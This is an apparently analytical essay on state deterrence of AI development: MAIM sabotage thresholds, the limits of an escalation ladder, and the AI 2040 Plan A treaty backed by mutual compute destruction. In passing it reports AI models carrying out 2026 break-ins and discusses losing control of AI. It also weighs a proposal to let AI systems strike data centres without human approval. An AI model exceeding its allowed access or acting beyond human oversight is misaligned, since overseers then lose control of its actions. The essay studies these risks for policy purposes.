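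These comparisons are weaker than they look, because rival states have no court to settle what counts as reasonable, and a rise in automation is not obvious to everyone the way a blackout is. A writer in the LessWrong discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* similarly argues that nuclear deterrence would work much less well if countries learned of a missile launch only when a panel of quarrelsome experts agreed that one had probably happened.

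At Anthropic, for example, the share of research led by AI rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to ratings by the company's own models. A rival government could have set its threshold for sabotage at several points during that rise.

| Possible red line | When Anthropic crossed it | Problem for a rival |
|---|---|---|
| AI leads 1% of the research | February or March | Far too little to justify sabotage |
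| AI leads 10% | Some time between March and August | Nothing visible happened at 10% |
| AI leads 25% | By August | The figure became public only in September |
| AI doubles the pace of progress | Possibly July; declared in November | Experts with inside access were unsure |
| AI does all the research without people | Not by November | It may then be too late to act |

The fourth row shows that even the company that set a threshold can find it hard to tell whether it has been met. Anthropic judged that its new model had not met its threshold for doubled progress, then declared the threshold met a day later. METR thought the company might have crossed it in July. For four months, a rival that had threatened sabotage at that threshold could reasonably have concluded either that Anthropic had crossed it or that it had not.

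A rival could instead try to forecast when the share would become dangerous. Taking the February figure as 1%, a straight line through the two points reaches 50% in February 2027 and 90% around November. An S-shaped curve through the same points, a common pattern when a new technology replaces an old one, reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% by about February 2027. Both forecasts are reasonable, but their dates for 90% are about nine months apart, which is longer than the average American lead over China.

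On this evidence, rivals had no good reason to sabotage Anthropic at any point up to November. People still controlled the research, and the pace of progress had roughly doubled, far less than the tenfold speed-up that makes recursion so threatening. But September would have been a good time for a rival to ask for inspections and say privately what would alarm it. A red line tied to a decision, such as letting AI approve its successor's design without a person's agreement, would be clearer than one set as a percentage, though outsiders would find it no easier to tell when it had been crossed.

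MAIM's supporters can fairly answer that a gradual danger calls for a gradual response. A state could move from questions to warnings to mild disruption as the share rose, and Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that early, limited steps would show a rival that it had gone too far. This is probably the best use of an escalation ladder. However, the rival could get used to each small step, and the state making the threat would still have to choose when to take the next one. Waiting another month would usually look safer than attacking, so the state might delay until waiting had become the more dangerous choice.

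### What is a delay worth?

Even if a state carried out successful sabotage, the target could restore its work from backups, replace the damaged equipment and carry on. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz isn't confident that sabotage would delay a large project even by months, and doubts that a few months' delay would achieve much.

The RAND researchers add that a credible threat might not deter, because a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. Abecassis also thinks sabotage would do too little harm to deter a determined rival. In the invented example used earlier to illustrate MAIM, country A valued an undisturbed project at 30 more than holding back and lost 40 if sabotage succeeded, so it held back once sabotage had more than a 43% chance of working. If A lost only 10, sabotage would have to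 work more than 75% of the time. If successful sabotage left A no worse off than holding back, A would always go ahead.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. If rivals threaten the riskiest kind of research most strongly, the state has a reason to choose a safer kind. It also has to divert money from research to protection. If it ignores every warning, its rivals learn that it is hostile and can justify stronger measures.

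This is a reasonable defence of a smaller claim. A state could expect the threat of sabotage to make a rival slower and more cautious, but not to make it stop. The threat would most restrain a government that had several ways to advance and could give up fully autonomous AI research while pursuing the others.

Delay also does more to keep the leader from dominating its rival than to keep it from losing control of its AI. If the leader is seven months ahead and sabotage sets it back three, its lead shrinks to four months and it is less able to dominate. But if it was about to lose control of its AI, it may still do so three months later, unless somebody uses the time to make the AI safer. A closer race could even make such safety work less likely, since in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

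Sabotage can disable a project whether or not anyone knows who did it. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to serve as a message, and most of that message is lost if the target blames its own engineers or the wrong country. A state that wants to be understood has to reveal itself, which makes retaliation more likely.

### Can a project be put out of reach?

A government that expects sabotage will try to protect its projects. Zvi points out that AI development now depends on large, obvious data centres, but a state willing to accept some inefficiency might spread the work out. He expects insiders to find it harder to disrupt a project as AIs do more of the work and check one another's results. States could also hide projects, fortify them or put them among civilian facilities, as some have done with military targets.

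Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be slow and expensive, and that powerful states could also block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A company that tried to protect itself against everything would fall behind less cautious competitors.

How long that remains true depends partly on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, which is still unsettled. If they do, AI-driven AI research will need sites too large to hide; otherwise, a state could run it on far fewer chips.

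Hendrycks and Khoja also count on lax security at AI companies, but Anthropic, for one, has since tightened its security, mainly to prevent theft. Hendrycks and Khoja treat heavy fortification as a sign of hostile intent, yet an outsider can't easily tell ordinary protection against thieves from preparation for a bid for dominance. A rival's chance of successful sabotage might therefore shrink without the rival learning anything about the company's intentions.

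### Could the threat start a war or drive research underground?

AI Frontiers describes how mutual threats could lead to an attack. Each country fears that the other will attack it if it seems close to superintelligence, so each has a reason to strike first. Espionage adds to the tension because a spy who learns enough to judge a rival's progress may also learn enough to copy it. The country being spied on might respond by tightening secrecy or lying about how far behind it was, which would make its rival's estimates even less reliable.

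The RAND researchers worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence, and call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that its rivals are defending themselves. They expect opinion to change as officials come to understand the danger, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

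They also argue that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader's project or stealing its models. This is one of their better arguments, because limited sabotage gives a frightened government an option short of war, and the government would still be frightened if it lost that option.

But the argument shows only that without MAIM, states would be tempted to attack, not that preparing for sabotage and announcing the threat would make an attack less likely than trying to reassure the other side. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer to start with cooperation and allow only that carefully crafted deterrence might help.

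The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 add a danger that the 2025 debate largely missed. If a similar accident hit a Chinese data centre while Beijing was expecting American sabotage, Chinese officials might not believe it was an accident.

The threat of sabotage could also undermine voluntary restraint if it made companies or states conceal more of their research. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on quick detection, so more secrecy could damage even agreements that had nothing to do with sabotage. Zvi thinks the rewards for hiding a project and breaking an agreement would be immense. MAIM's inspections might prevent this concealment if states accepted them early, but a state that expects an attack may be reluctant to show its rival potential targets.

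### A state that expects to win

Suppose country A in the earlier example values an undisturbed project at 300 instead of 30. It still loses 40 if sabotage succeeds, but now holds back only if sabotage has more than an 88% chance of working. A government might value success this highly because it thinks it is about to gain lasting security, or because it is sure its AI will obey. An AGI that follows instructions could therefore make the government it obeys harder to deter.

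A confident government may also doubt that anyone will act. Zvi argues that MAIM works only if states believe that another major power takes superintelligence seriously and will try to stop a bid for it, and that the attempt will either succeed or lead to total war. North Korea correctly gambled that no country would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons. The record is mixed, since Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, but a government that wants to take the risk can cite North Korea as a precedent.

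Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, they question whether states would have the foresight to consider aggressive measures, and whether either superpower could gain a decisive lead when the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many American national-security analysts already understand the stakes and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert. A recursion could also turn a lead of months into a much larger one.

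They don't believe a state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected the strong response they describe. That is plausible, but their critics doubt that a state would expect such a response. The leaders who would have to order an attack may not understand the danger, even if analysts do, or they may hope the problem will go away.

The threat can have an effect even if the sabotage might fail. At a value of 30, a 50% chance of successful sabotage was enough to make A hold back. MAIM is therefore more likely to influence a government that is undecided about unlimited research than one convinced it can win safely, although the convinced government is the one its supporters most need it to influence.

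### Sabotage as the penalty for breaking a treaty

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, whose Plan A also relies on the threat of destroying a rival's AI, but puts an agreement first. The plan is a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow its arrival until the world is ready.

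Under the agreement described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones into licensed data centres, where each could inspect the other's work. They would set a limit on AI capabilities and raise it together. The group estimates that the countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

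The penalty for cheating is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". As Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes it, nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China's would be in Canada, within America's. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep working. If one country broke the agreement, the other would withdraw permission and destroy the data centres within its reach.

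| | MAIM | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| **What comes first** | Threats, which might lead to an agreement | An agreement, which the threat enforces |
| **What brings a response** | A bid for dominance, especially a recursion | A breach of the agreed rules |
| **How rivals find out** | Mainly by espionage at first | Through inspectors and monitoring equipment |
| **Why projects are vulnerable** | Large data centres are hard to protect | Each country puts its data centres within the other's reach |
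| **Intended result** | A standoff for some years, then stronger verification | Joint, controlled progress to superintelligence |

Plan A answers some of the objections to MAIM. Inspectors would see more than spies, and a negotiated limit would be clearer than a vague warning about recursion. But both governments would have to accept far more at the start than they would under MAIM. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient land instead of countries with their own interests. He also thinks the exposed data centres could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm, for fear of losing its own.

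Forethought's main concern is what happens if the agreement fails after years of building chips. Plan A slows software progress from about 2030, but the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, so even a brief delay in detecting a breach could be fatal.

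The government that discovers the breach might also decide not to respond. Nuclear deterrence stops Russia from attacking because America would strike back. In the same way, fear of retaliation can protect a country that breaks the agreement. If America broke it, China might leave American data centres alone because America would destroy China's in return.

China might even be worse off for carrying out the threat. In Plan A it would have 20% of the world's computing power by 2040, compared with America's 35%. If both countries lost their data centres, they would have to rely on stored chips, and America would have about ten times as many. Each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots to prevent a quick recovery. Forethought thinks this would mean destroying most of the physical economy, which few leaders would order over a disputed breach. MAIM has the same difficulty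 whenever the target can retaliate in kind.

As one remedy, Forethought suggests having highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres as soon as they detect a breach, without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it would exclude from the decision the people who might recognise a false alarm. It would also give AI the power to start an attack, even though the plan is meant to keep AI under control.

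Forethought leans towards freezing the growth in chips first instead, and letting software improve slowly. Governments could still add chips later, and if the agreement broke down, any intelligence explosion that followed would be less violent. The drawback is that a secret project could use stolen software, whereas new data centres are hard to steal. Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A overall and isn't sure which approach is safer.

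A country might also sign the agreement and cheat. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret project would win at under 10% and infers that it wouldn't be worth attempting. A commenter on its blog replied that China could still gain, because the agreement would slow America even if the secret project failed. The threat of destruction weakens the commenter's argument only if a rival would really carry it out, in which case a country caught cheating could lose nearly all its legal data centres as well.

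### What governments have said

A government could adopt MAIM openly by saying what research it would sabotage, or it could prepare in secret. Secret preparations might let it disable a project, but they can't deter a rival that doesn't know about them.

The main public statements of American and Chinese policy neither adopt nor reject the doctrine. The White House's action plan sets no limit on the pace of research, so rivals have no stated threshold to stay below. Trump did not define the "joint guardrails" he announced in November.

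Trump would find it hard to announce such a threat while refusing limits at home. If Washington said it would sabotage any company that let AI design its successors unsupervised, Beijing could apply the same rule to OpenAI or Anthropic. The threat would fit China's public position better, because Xi has said AI must always remain under human control. But he has not said what China would do if an American company gave up that control.

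A more cautious start would be to use the incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September. Each government could tell the other which developments in AI research would alarm it, without threatening to attack. Each would then at least know the other's limits before a company reached them.
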